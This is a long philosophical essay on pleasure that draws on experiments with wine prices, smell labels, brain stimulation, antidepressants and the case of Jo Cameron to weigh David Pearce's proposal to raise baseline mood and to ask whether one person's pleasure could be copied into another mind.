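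Musical anhedonia shows that hearing music well isn't enough for enjoying it. This is compatible with the weaker form of the constitutive claim, that someone's enjoyment of a song is partly made of her hearing it. A cake is partly made of flour, even though flour alone isn't enough to make one.

### Prices and labels

The simplest way to change someone's pleasure in a stimulus without changing the stimulus is to tell her something about it. Hilke Plassmann and colleagues did this with wine in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008). Twenty people lay in a scanner and sipped what they thought were five different wines, each presented with a price. There were only three wines, and two of them were served twice, once at a low price and once at a high one. For example, a $90 wine was also presented as a $10 wine.

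People rated the same wine as more pleasant when they thought it cost more. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* cites this experiment as an example of how people can overvalue expensive things because they expect them to be better. The higher price also increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes whose activity tends to rise with reported pleasantness. The researchers found no such change in the areas that first process taste. When the same people tasted the wines again some weeks later without prices, they no longer preferred the ones that had seemed expensive.

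Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, including Plassmann, also scanned people who tasted identical wines at different prices (*How context alters value*, 2017). They found that the effect of price on pleasantness depended on the brain's valuation system working with a region at the very front of the brain.

The price might make the taste itself more pleasant, or it might add a second pleasure, in the thought of drinking something expensive. It might instead change only the rating people give, if they are embarrassed to be unimpressed by a $90 wine. The scans make the last explanation less likely, but don't show which of the other two is right. Someone enjoying the thought of drinking an expensive wine has a pleasure of Chloe's kind, which would stop if they learned the truth.

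Whichever is right, the drinker's understanding of the wine has changed along with the pleasure, so the experiment doesn't raise pleasure while everything else stays the same. Philosophers who say that pleasure depends on what people understand would expect this result. It gives them only limited support, because it shows that changing a belief can change a pleasure, not that nothing else can.

There is direct evidence that labelling a smell changes more than pleasure. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues (2005) mixed isovaleric acid, which is found in both cheese and sweat, with a cheddar smell. *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion* describes how people smelled this mixture while seeing either "cheddar cheese" or "body odor" on a screen. They rated it significantly more pleasant when they thought it was cheese, and activity in the medial orbitofrontal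 cortex and a neighbouring region reflected the difference. The words had some effect on this activity even when people smelled only clean air, so part of the response was to the word.

*Odor quality profile is partially influenced by verbal cues* tested how people described the smell as well as how pleasant they found it. The researchers divided 96 students into three groups and asked them to rate isovaleric acid on 146 descriptions, with either a blank screen or a label such as "Cheese". The label changed some of these ratings. So a person who reads "body odor" to some extent smells something different than she would under another name, as well as liking it less.

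The cheese experiment therefore doesn't prove that the same experience can be pleasant or unpleasant, because the content of the experience changed even though the molecules were the same. The content changed only partially, since much of the description stayed the same. To find out whether any of the change in pleasantness happened without a change in content, researchers could compare people who described the smell in the same way but had seen different labels.

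### The girl who found everything funny

*Electric current stimulates laughter* (Fried, Wilson and colleagues, 1998) reported the best-known case of pleasure produced by electric current. Doctors had placed electrodes on the surface of the brain of AK, a 16-year-old girl, to find the source of her epileptic seizures. When they passed current through a small area near the top of her left frontal lobe, she smiled, and with more current she laughed. She also felt amused.

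Whenever the doctors asked AK what was making her laugh, she named something in front of her. According to The Independent's *The secrets of mirth control*, she would find the wall or the surgeons hilarious, depending on which she was looking at. She told the surgeons, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that."

The Independent takes this to mean that the current made AK merry in general, and that her brain then connected the merriment with whatever she could see. If so, her amusement had no object for at least a moment, and the conceptual claim is false.

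But the current might instead have made the surgeons seem funny to AK from the start. After a few drinks, someone may find a friend's dull story hilarious. The alcohol causes their amusement, but they are amused by the story, and they needn't have been amused at nothing first. On this reading, AK's amusement always had an object, and the current only made her much easier to amuse.

Alternatively, the current might have made AK laugh, and she might have concluded that something must be funny. Results from other patients make this less likely. *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth, induced by electrical stimulation* (Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues, 2006) describes a patient who smiled and laughed without feeling amused when doctors stimulated a different region. Another patient, stimulated on the underside of the temporal lobe, felt amused without laughing at some levels of current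 and felt amused before laughing at others. So laughing doesn't always make people feel amused, and amusement doesn't require it. AK might have been different, since her electrodes were somewhere else.

AK's report fits both of the first two readings, because on either one she would sincerely say that the surgeons were funny. A patient who felt amused but couldn't find anything funny would be better evidence of a pleasure without an object. One woman's case is close to this. When doctors stimulated her left inferior frontal gyrus, she laughed and felt amused, and afterwards she said that "something was making me laugh". She couldn't tell them what it was when they asked, whereas someone amused by a friend's story can usually at least say that it was the story.

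This patient probably felt amusement that had no object, or none she was aware of. But she also said "you guys are making me laugh", so she may have been amused by the doctors without being able to say what was funny about them, as often happens with ordinary amusement.

AK's case matters even if her amusement always had an object. When she looked from the wall to the surgeons, she became amused at them instead, though neither had done anything funny. How the surgeons looked to her might still be part of her amusement at them, as the constitutive claim requires. But it doesn't explain why she was amused, since she would have found almost anything else just as funny.

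AK could even answer a question like Moran's, about what she found pleasant. She said what was funny about the surgeons, that they were "standing around like that", but that wasn't why she was amused. Ana's answer that she likes the way the tune comes back is surely closer to the truth, but being able to give it doesn't prove that her pleasure depends on the tune.

An increase in amusement can also last much longer. *Positive Emotions from Brain Injury* describes a man who lost much of his right frontal lobe and the front of his right temporal lobe. Afterwards, he found ordinary events funny and said he was very happy. He could still recognise jokes. But his personality had changed in other ways, and he constantly made silly jokes, so the injury hardly raised his pleasure alone.

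Doctors tested more of a patient's mental functioning when they stimulated the cingulum bundle, a tract of nerve fibres deep in the brain. Neuroscience News' *Laughter May Be the Best Medicine…For Brain Surgery* reports that two epilepsy patients smiled and said their mood had improved, and laughed when the current was higher. One of them took tests of attention, memory and language during the stimulation and did normally on all of them, except for recalling a list of words after a delay. This counts against the idea that a better mood always comes with a general change in how well a person thinks. But the tests don't show that the rest of the patient's experience stayed the same, because a person can do equally well on a memory test whether the room looks friendly or bleak.

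### Signals that different pleasures share

If one brain signal carried the pleasantness of every experience, and other signals carried everything else, raising pleasure by itself would look much more feasible. Several teams have looked for such a signal by training computers to recognise patterns in brain scans.

In *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals* (2014), Junichi Chikazoe and colleagues scanned sixteen people while they looked at pictures and while they tasted liquids. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the activity pattern for a pleasant picture was more like that for a pleasant taste than that for an unpleasant picture. The patterns were similar enough across people that the researchers could use some people's scans to predict how pleasant another person found something. Patterns elsewhere in the brain reflected the pleasantness of pictures only or of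 tastes only.

Later and related studies had similar results. *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses* used a model trained on other people to identify how pleasant a person found video and sound clips, after removing the effects of the clips' simple features. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, from 2024, found some brain areas that tracked the value of both sights and sounds, and others that tracked the value of only one. It studied the value people had learned to expect from each option, which isn't quite the same as how much they enjoyed it.

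Studies of unpleasantness provide similar evidence. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, used scans of 121 people to find a pattern of brain activity that predicts how bad an upsetting picture makes someone feel, and tested it on 61 more. The pattern distinguished strong from weak emotion with 93.5 percent accuracy, but didn't respond to physical pain. Marta Čeko and colleagues (2022), in *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, looked for both shared and separate patterns in 55 people exposed to painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures. One pattern predicted how unpleasant people found all four, which suggests that distress and pain have something in common. Each of the four also had a pattern of its own.

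These findings give some support to both sides of the dispute about heterogeneity, since the brain handles the unpleasantness of different experiences differently but also shows a pattern common to them. That pattern needn't reflect a shared feeling. It might be like the prices that let McTaggart's merchant compare his cargoes. It might reflect how much a person likes something, as attitude theorists would expect, or just her preparation to rate it, since participants in these studies rated their experiences.

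The patterns also needn't form the single scale that the simplest version of the dimension view implies. *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, published in May 2026, found that the brain handles pleasant and unpleasant smells partly separately and partly together. People experience smells on a continuous range from very nasty to very nice, but the brain may build this range from separate signals. This doesn't refute Moen, who was describing how experiences feel, not how the brain produces them. But it does mean that increasing pleasure and reducing displeasure might require different methods.

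A common pattern of brain activity makes it more plausible that someone could increase the pleasantness of an experience without changing the rest of it. But scans only show which patterns occur together, and the regions might be so closely connected that changing the common signal would always change the others. To find out, researchers would have to strengthen the common signal while a person heard the same piece of music, then ask her what it sounded like and how much she enjoyed it.

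## Raising a person's ordinary mood

The experiments on music and taste briefly changed particular pleasures. David Pearce, a British philosopher, wants to raise people's ordinary mood, whatever they are doing. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he called for using biotechnology to end suffering in all living things and replace it with lasting well-being. In his talk *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), on the website HedWeb, he explains why he thinks this is possible.

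Pearce starts from baseline mood, which twin studies suggest is partly inherited. He thinks better circumstances can't make people much happier for long, because they tend to return to their baseline. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* compares his view with the experience of Mill, who was depressed in his early twenties. Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, and answered no. Pearce may understate how much circumstances matter, since some surveys suggest that marriage, divorce and disability have lasting effects on well-being.

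Electrodes in the brain's reward system might keep someone blissful, and Pearce says the effect doesn't wear off. But a person who felt equally blissful whatever happened would stop responding to her surroundings and wouldn't want to raise children. Drugs might work better, though he would prefer to change people's genes so that nobody needed lifelong medication. He takes hyperthymic people as his model, a small minority who are nearly always very happy, but happier at some times than others. They are typically energetic and productive, and they respond sensibly to events. Pearce wants everyone's mood to rise and fall as theirs does, around a much higher baseline.

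He thinks people could keep most of their preferences. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could go on preferring Mozart and enjoy both much more. On his view, people are guided by how much better one thing feels than another, so the overall level doesn't matter.

Interviewed by William Joy in *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), Pearce repeated that a higher baseline needn't change anyone's values or relationships, then called this "the homely story I tell a conservative audience". He would like to change many preferences, such as the desire for status. But the claim about the baseline matters most here, because if it is true, someone could raise a person's happiness without changing her projects.

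### Adding 6 to everything

Suppose Ana has three ways to spend an evening. Staying at a dull party would feel like −2, reading at home like 3, and playing duets with a friend like 5. If Pearce's treatment adds 6 to everything, these become 4, 9 and 11. The duets are still 2 points better than reading, and reading is still 5 points better than the party. If Ana compares all three, she will make the same choice as before.

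But people don't always compare their options. Ana may leave anything that feels worse than nothing, which is a useful rule when she doesn't know what else she could do. Following it, she would have left the party if her feeling there were −2, but she stays because it is 4.

The treatment could fix this by changing the rule to "leave anything that feels below 6". Animals looking for food do best with a rule like this. A bird should leave a bush when it is finding fewer berries there than it could expect to find elsewhere, even if some berries are left. So a higher baseline need not make Ana put up with dull parties, but the treatment has to change something besides the baseline.

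A ceiling on how good Ana can feel would cause more trouble. In an interview with Plausible Futures, Pearce suggested asking people how they feel on a scale from −10 to 10, though he admitted that this isn't an exact science. If 10 is also the best that Ana can feel, the three evenings become 4, 9 and 10, and the duets are only 1 point better than reading. If the treatment adds 12, all three evenings are at 10, and she would feel no better for leaving the party. Pearce himself makes this objection to the electrodes. He therefore needs to raise the ceiling along with the baseline, or keep the baseline well below the ceiling.

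Even without a ceiling, Ana might find it harder to tell 11 from 9 than 5 from 3. Both pairs are two points apart, but the difference between 11 and 9 would no longer guide her.

Adding 6 can also reverse a preference when the options last for different lengths of time. Suppose Ana can have ten more years at an average of 5, or give up some risky pleasures and have fourteen at 3. If she adds up pleasure as Bentham did, the totals are 50 and 42, so she should keep the risky pleasures. With 6 added to every year, they are 110 and 126, so she should give them up. So raising everyone's mood by the same amount would give them a reason to be more careful with their lives. The reversal doesn't happen with evenings, because the rest of the evening still gets its 6 points if one activity ends early.

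### The happiness equation

In 2014, Robb Rutledge and colleagues published an equation that predicts how happy people say they are from moment to moment. Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness* describes how people made decisions about money in a brain scanner while answering the question "how happy are you at this moment?" again and again. They could take a safe amount or gamble. The equation, which *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives in full, is

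Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Here t is the latest round of the game, and each sum runs over every round j from the first to the latest. The other terms are these:

- CR is the certain reward, the amount a person gets if she takes the safe option.
- EV is the expected value of a gamble she takes, meaning what it would pay on average.
- RPE is the reward prediction error, or what the gamble actually pays minus its expected value. It is positive for a pleasant surprise and negative for a disappointment.
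- The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are how strongly each of these affects her happiness.
- The forgetting factor γ is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, the effect of an event halves with each new round.
- The constant w₀ is how happy she would be if nothing in the game affected her.

Suppose Ana rates her happiness from 0 to 100, with w₀ = 50, w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 2. In the first round, she takes a gamble with an even chance of £10 or nothing, so its expected value is £5. If she wins, the surprise is +5 and her happiness is 50 + 5 + 10 = 65. If she loses, the surprise is −5 and her happiness is 50 + 5 − 10 = 45. The table compares two ways of making her happier after a win.

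| | After a win | After a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 65 | 45 | 55 |
| Constant raised by 10 | 75 | 55 | 65 |
| Response to surprises doubled | 75 | 35 | 55 |

Both changes bring her happiness to 75 if she wins. But raising the constant also helps her when she loses, while doubling her response to surprises makes losing worse. Doubling the response doesn't raise her average happiness either, because good and bad surprises cancel out in a fair game.

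Pearce wants to raise the constant, but a drug may instead make a person respond more strongly to what happens. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that in a later experiment by Rutledge's team, boosting dopamine amplified the effect of surprises on happiness. So if a drug takes Ana's pleasure in the cello from 6 to 8, we should also ask how she feels when she plays badly or does something she dislikes. If she feels better then too, the drug may have lifted her mood in general. If she feels the same or worse, it has probably strengthened her responses.

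The constant and the forgetting factor also separate two ideas that people easily confuse. In *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project*, the blogger reductholism distinguishes the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of good and bad feelings to wear off, from the set-point, the level that people return to. Someone could have a higher set-point and still get used to good news as fast as before, or could enjoy good news for longer without having a higher set-point than anyone else.

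The equation has held up fairly well. Rutledge's team found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a similar game on their phones. According to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, a 2021 replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the original results. Researchers still use versions of the equation. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026), for example, tested versions with extra terms for what happens to a partner in the game.

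But the details depend on the task. Bastien Blain and Rutledge found in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020) that people's happiness followed what they were learning about their chances of winning more closely than it followed the size of the rewards. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, a simpler version of the equation accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings.

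All these versions include a constant, which researchers usually treat as a measure of baseline mood. This fits the idea that part of mood doesn't depend on recent events. But the constant covers everything that stays the same during a short game, including the effects of a quarrel last week or an unpaid bill. The equation also can't show that anyone could raise the constant without changing the other terms.

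### How mood affects what things seem to be worth

If we add 6 to each of Ana's evenings, we assume that a good mood makes everything better by the same amount. Eran Eldar and Yael Niv (2015) found that mood can work more like a multiplier. They changed people's moods and had them learn which choices paid best. *Parameters as Trait Indicators* explains their model, in which a reward seems bigger to someone in a good mood and a loss seems worse to someone in a bad one. One number in the model, f, sets the strength of this effect and differs from person to person.

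If a good mood makes every reward seem 50% larger, reading goes from 3 to 4.5 and the duets from 5 to 7.5. The duets still rate higher, now by 3 points instead of 2. But suppose Ana tries one café in a good mood and an equally good one in a bad mood. She may go on preferring the first because she wrongly learned that it was better.

A permanently better mood might cause fewer mistakes of this kind, since she would visit every café in much the same mood. But she might underrate her old friends until she had seen enough of them after the treatment. Her opinion of them would rest partly on evenings before it, while she would have met new acquaintances only in her better mood.

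In *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016), Eldar and Niv, with Rutledge and Raymond Dolan, suggest why mood affects learning. Suppose a busker earns more than she expected at three stations in a row. Perhaps people all over the city are feeling generous this week, so she should expect more at the fourth station too. A good mood would raise her expectations everywhere, so she wouldn't have to learn about each station separately. But the mood is useful only until her expectations match what she earns. If it lasts longer, she will keep expecting more than she gets.

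This is a reason to worry about Pearce's proposal, but not a decisive one. A higher baseline would mislead people if their brains treated it as a sign that things were getting better, but otherwise they could feel good all the time without expecting each station to give a larger reward than the last. Researchers could test this by having hyperthymic people learn about new rewards and checking whether they keep overestimating them.

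The evidence that mood changes learning is also mixed. *What is in the feedback?* found that people who had been made sad did no worse than others on a learning task. In 2025, *Implicit learning across varying temporal scales* found that people with less stable moods were slower to pick up visual patterns that recurred over several days, but not patterns within a single session. That study compared different people without changing anyone's mood, and this finding concerns how stable their moods were rather than how good.

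### Antidepressants and friendly faces

Catherine Harmer and colleagues at Oxford have argued that antidepressants change what people notice before they change how people feel. *From neuroscience to evidence based psychological treatments* describes experiments in which healthy volunteers took an antidepressant and then did tasks such as recognising happy faces and recalling words for good character traits. They did better than without the drug, in one case only three hours after a single dose. In some of these experiments, the volunteers' mood hadn't changed.

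If Harmer is right, a depressed person who takes the drug first finds her colleagues' faces a little friendlier. Over the following weeks, seeing people as friendlier improves her mood. The drug would then make her happier by changing how things seem to her, as philosophers who tie happiness to a person's understanding would expect.

In *Early changes in emotional processing as a marker of clinical response*, Godlewska, Browning and colleagues (2016) tested this on 35 depressed patients who took escitalopram for six weeks. They scanned the patients' brains before treatment and after seven days, while the patients looked at fearful and happy faces. By the end of treatment, symptoms had fallen by at least half in 22 patients. According to *Cognitive neuropsychological theory of antidepressant action*, the brains of those 22 patients had already changed more by day seven than those of the other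 13, although the two groups' improvement did not yet differ significantly.

The change in the brain's response to faces came before the recovery, but it may not have caused it. It might be the first sign that the drug is working, while something else lifts the patient's mood. The comparison between patients who recovered and those who didn't also had no placebo group, so some patients may have been getting better anyway.

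A much larger trial has since found no lasting effect on how people see faces. *Do antidepressants change our interpretations of facial emotions?* (McKenzie, Bone and colleagues, 2026) studied 478 people who had recovered from depression and had been taking antidepressants for more than two years. Half continued, and the other half switched to a placebo without knowing it. Participants saw 45 faces, ranging from very happy to very sad, and judged each as happy or sad. The two groups called about the same number of faces happy, both after 12 weeks and after a year. But 56 percent of those who stopped the drug became depressed again within the year, compared with 39 percent of those who continued.

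This counts against the idea that antidepressants keep people well by helping them keep seeing faces as happy. It is weaker evidence that mood can change while faces look the same. At 12 weeks, the people who had stopped taking antidepressants scored 2.4 points higher on a questionnaire about depressive symptoms. In this trial, people called about 0.2 fewer faces happy for each extra point, so we would expect those who had stopped to call about half a face fewer happy. The margin of error ran from half a face fewer to one face more, so it barely includes that difference. By the end of the year, only half of the participants were still following the treatment they had started with.

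Recognising emotions in faces may also be the wrong thing to test. *Negative bias in encoding and recall memory in depressed patients* (2025) studied people who were still depressed despite taking antidepressants. They recalled fewer positive words about themselves than healthy people did, but were no different at recognising emotions in faces. Testing Katz's suggestion that treating depression should bring broad changes of attitude would therefore require measuring more than responses to faces.

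### Jo Cameron

Pearce's favourite example of a high baseline is Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland. At 66, she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a normally painful hand operation. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues then examined her and reported her case in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (2019). She had often burned herself without feeling it, and sometimes noticed only when she smelled burning flesh. She was talkative, happy and optimistic, and scored 0 on questionnaires for both anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. But she often lost her keys and forgot words in the middle of a sentence.

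Habib and colleagues found that Cameron lacked a small piece of DNA next to a gene called FAAH, in a stretch they named FAAH-OUT. She also had a common variant of FAAH itself. This gene makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like chemical the body produces. Cameron's blood had 70 percent more anandamide than that of four other people. Her son had the deletion without the variant, and felt less pain than most people but more than she did.

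The genetic explanation is plausible but not certain. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) found that FAAH-OUT regulates FAAH. But Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of a group that hopes to reproduce Cameron's condition in animals mentions an informal search of a large British database, which found a few other people with her combination of mutations. None was unusually resistant to pain. The common variant doesn't seem to improve mood much by itself. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism in People With Opioid and Methamphetamine Use Disorders*, a 2026 study of 412 people, found no significant link between the variant and anxiety or depression, though people with drug problems may not be typical.

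Whatever the cause, Cameron's life seems to support Pearce. She has been married twice, taught children with special needs, goes to political protests, and cries at sad films. She plainly cares about things and prefers some to others. But when her first husband killed himself, she was back at work the day after the funeral. She says she wasn't being cold, and that she had to go on and help everyone else. She may have cared about him as much as any wife would without feeling the usual grief. Helm would find that hard to accept, because he thinks caring about someone consists partly in being liable to such feelings.

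But Cameron may not be an example of a *raised* mood. The questionnaires measure symptoms, so her score of 0 means only that she has none. Perhaps her condition removes bad feelings and leaves good ones as they are. Ana's party, book and duets would then go from −2, 3 and 5 to 0, 3 and 5, rather than to 4, 9 and 11. Cameron has had the condition all her life, so nobody can compare how much she enjoys things with and without it.

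Cameron's burns show what can happen when the rule "leave what feels below zero" stops working, but they don't show that being happy has to lead to such injuries. Pearce, quoted on the website Qualia Computing, gives the example of his colleague Anders Sandberg, who says he has a "ridiculously high hedonic set-point" but feels pain normally. One man's description of himself is not much evidence, but it suggests that a person can have a high ordinary mood without Cameron's insensitivity to pain.

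### A little happier

Deep brain stimulation can change a person's mood within minutes. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery under the skin, and a doctor can adjust the voltage. "How Happy Is Too Happy?" (2012), by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens.

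Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes how, after the man needed a new battery, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his feelings out of 10. At 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts, they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts, his happiness was 10, his anxiety had gone, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

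They settled on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up so that he could be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, partly because he thought a person should have room for moods to rise or fall and for good events to feel good. The man later stopped coming to his appointments.

Nothing in his life improved as the voltage rose from 1 to 4, which is good evidence that mood can rise a long way without any change in a person's projects or circumstances. It is less clear what happened to the rest of his experience. He was one patient rating his feelings in one session, and his anxiety changed along with his happiness. A hospital room probably looks different to someone whose anxiety has just vanished. Synofzik's point about good events applies most clearly at 4 volts, where the patient had already reached the highest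 rating. At 3 volts, a small increase in mood might have left plenty of room for higher ratings.

Other patients' perceptions do seem to have changed. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats severe depression by stimulating a different region, area 25. When Mayberg first switched on the current, one patient felt as if she had seen the first shoots of spring after a long winter, and lost the feeling when the current stopped. Another suddenly noticed more colour and light in the room. Mayberg thinks the treatment removes something painful rather than adding pleasure, and that patients have to do the rest themselves. If so, she isn't doing what Pearce proposes, but her patients' experiences are still a reason to doubt that a better mood leaves everything looking the same.

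Stimulation can also change what people want. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a 28-year-old man who became overexcited and had an unusually strong sex drive. Both problems got worse at 3 volts or more and went away when doctors reduced the voltage to 1. Nautilus also retells a 1986 case of a woman who could control an electrode in her brain. She spent whole days pressing the button, neglected her family, and got a sore on the finger she used. She may have kept pressing because her desire for the current grew, rather than her pleasure from it.

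Schlaepfer, who treats depression by stimulating a bundle of fibres in the reward system, told Nautilus that his patients have never become overexcited in this way. Too much current only makes them tingle, as if they had drunk too much coffee. So the change in what people want may depend on the electrode's position and the strength of the current, rather than on how good they feel.

### Whether a different brain could do better

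All of this evidence comes from brains in which the same chemicals have several effects. Dopamine affects both learning and happiness. Anandamide affects pain, anxiety and memory, which might explain why Cameron loses her keys. Changing one of these things therefore tends to change others.

Mood and learning might be connected only because of how the brain is built. Cabin heat and the engine are connected in this way in a petrol car, which warms its passengers with waste heat and so can't give them much until the engine is warm. An electric car can heat the cabin while parked, with no engine running. If mood and learning are connected in the same way, Pearce could accept every result above and reply that he wants to redesign the brain.

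To show that no brain could do what he wants, we would need an argument about what a good mood is. The idea that mood represents momentum does not supply one. If being in a good mood is partly a matter of things seeming to get better, nobody could improve a person's mood without changing how things seem to her. But a mood can signal improvement when nothing is improving, just as a mood that sums up how a person's life is going can be mistaken. Ana could therefore be in such a mood and keep her cello, her friends and her opinion of Beethoven, though this leaves open whether the mood would be fitting.

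Pearce also claims, more boldly, that people could keep states that serve the functions of pain, anxiety and guilt without the nasty feelings. He points out that a robot can avoid acid without suffering. Whether this is possible for people depends partly on what pleasure is. If pleasantness is a feeling or a dimension of experience, Ana's party at 4 could feel mildly good and she would still go home, because her new rule is to leave anything below 6. She might even have a state that served every function of a toothache but felt nice.

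Heathwood's desire theory allows less. It can account for the party, since Ana can want what she feels there for its own sake while wanting more strongly to play duets. But one effect of a toothache is to make her want that very sensation to stop, whatever else is on offer. On the desire theory, this desire is what makes the toothache unpleasant, so no change to her genes could preserve the desire without the unpleasantness.

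## Whether a pleasure could be moved to another mind

Pearce would change how good Ana feels, but the pleasure would still be hers. Hedonists also compare and add up different people's pleasures, and some hope to produce pleasure in minds very unlike Ana's. This raises the question of what it would take for Ben to have the pleasure that Ana has, which could mean any of three things.

1. Moving: the very episode of pleasure that Ana is having at ten past seven this evening leaves her and becomes Ben's.
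2. Copying: Ben has a pleasure exactly like hers, and she keeps her own.
3. Matching: Ben has as much pleasure as she does, whatever kind of pleasure it is.

Moving a pleasure seems as impossible as moving a sneeze. Someone could make Ben sneeze just as Ana did, but the sneeze would be his own. Perhaps two people could share a pleasure. The philosopher Roelofs argues that the experiences of different subjects could be united in one consciousness, though probably only if the subjects overlap. If Ana's and Ben's brains had a region in common, one pleasure might belong to both of them. But the pleasure wouldn't have left Ana, and ordinary people's brains don't share a region.

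Hedonists need to compare amounts of pleasure in different minds, but they don't need to move a pleasure from one mind to another. If a council can afford either a concert hall or a swimming pool, Bentham would tell it to build whichever brings more pleasure. A bowl of lentils and a bar of chocolate can contain the same number of calories and have little else in common. Similarly, Ana's hour of playing and Ben's hour of gardening might contain equal amounts of pleasure even if nobody could copy either one. Mill would also need to compare quality, since he thinks equal amounts of pleasure may differ in quality.

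### Pleasure and money

Marcus Singer argued in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961) that it makes no sense to talk about a sum of pleasure. He thought that doing so treats pleasure like money, which we can think of apart from its owners. We can ask how much money there is in the universe because there is a way to calculate it, but Singer thought there was no such method for pleasure. McGill (2009), in *The Idea of Happiness*, replies that on Singer's view, when a thousand employees hear they are getting a pay rise, the pleasure of all of them is no greater than the pleasure of one.

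This reply is too quick, because Singer can agree that it is better to please a thousand people than one just by counting people. Suppose a company can give 1,000 employees 1 point of pleasure each with small bonuses, or 200 employees 6 points each with large ones. The small bonuses please more people, but the large ones produce more pleasure, 1,200 points against 1,000. This calculation assumes that a point for one employee equals a point for another, and Singer could fairly ask how anybody knows that.

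Singer's contrast between pleasure and money is weaker. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) cites the observation that a ten-dollar bill seems to have a value of its own, though this depends on other people being willing to accept it. Money's value therefore depends on people too, yet we can still add it up. Singer's real objection is that we have no method for comparing different people's pleasures.

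### How much of Ana Ben would need

Copying still matters to anyone who wants Ben to have the same pleasure as Ana, not just an equal amount of pleasure. How much of Ana's mind he would need depends on what pleasure is.

If pleasure is a single separate feeling, Ben would need only a brain signal. Researchers would find the brain activity that produces Ana's 6 and reproduce it in him while he filled in his tax form. This is slightly more plausible now that some people's brain scans have been found to predict how pleasant others find things. On Bramble's version of this view, the signal would also have to follow the pattern of Ana's pleasure.

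If pleasantness is a dimension of experience, it can't be copied without an experience to belong to. To have a pleasure exactly like Ana's, Ben would need her whole experience of playing, including the sound and the feel of the bow. To hear the tune as returning, he would also have to remember hearing it earlier, or seem to. If, as some philosophers think, the parts of a conscious state are only aspects of the whole, he might even need to feel Ana's hunger and her stiff shoulder. Matching her pleasure is much easier on this account. As Moen understands pleasure, Ben only needs some experience of his own that is just as pleasant.

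On an attitude view, Ben would need the right thoughts. Heathwood argues in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire, which means roughly that someone wants something and believes she is getting it. Ben would therefore need to want to play the suite well and believe that he was doing so. He would have to know what a suite is, but he wouldn't have to be able to play one, because he could be sitting in an armchair and falsely believe he was playing.

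Aristotle would require Ben to be a cellist and to be playing in order to have Ana's pleasure. He thinks horses, dogs and people have different pleasures because they live differently, and he quotes Heraclitus's remark that donkeys would prefer sweepings to gold. On this view, nobody could give a donkey Ana's pleasure without giving it abilities that donkeys lack.

On Helm's theory, Ben would need Ana's concerns as well as her skill, so he would also hesitate before going on a skiing holiday and be upset if the neighbours asked him to stop playing. Copying one hour's pleasure would therefore change much of the rest of his week. But it wouldn't turn him into Ana, because people who care about the cello in this way can differ in almost everything else.

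The accounts also disagree about minds that differ from Ana's much more than Ben's does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, consider language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a memory and the ability to plan. They think these programs probably have no pleasant sensations if pleasure is a feeling or a dimension of experience. If it is an attitude, small changes might be enough to give them pleasant sensations, such as letting them represent which of their own representations they want. Iwan Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews three studies that found internal states in language models that are positive or negative and vary in strength. He thinks these states may not work like pleasure and displeasure, because there is much less evidence that they make a model seek more or less of something.

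### Becoming someone else

The more Ben must become like Ana to feel her pleasure, the less clear it is that he would benefit. In Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that nobody would choose to have the whole world if he first had to become someone else. He adds that God already possesses the good. He seems to mean that if we only wanted *somebody* to have the good, we would already have what we wanted.

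This doesn't matter if we care only about the total amount of pleasure, which is the same whoever has it. But hedonism about well-being is a theory of what is good for a particular person. If a machine replaced Ben's mind with a copy of Ana's, there might be more pleasure in the world, but it's hard to see how Ben would be better off.

Less drastic changes are easier to accept. Aristotle thinks that a person is, above all, the part of him that thinks. Ben could learn new fingerings, or come to like Bach, without becoming somebody else. Ana changed over her two years of practice and was still there to enjoy the result.

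In Book X, Aristotle says that nobody would choose to have a child's intellect all his life, however much he enjoyed the things children enjoy. The words "however much" imply that a child's pleasures could be as great as an adult's, but Aristotle denies that they would be equally worth having. A hedonist could reply, as with the oyster, that adults wrongly imagine they would be bored.

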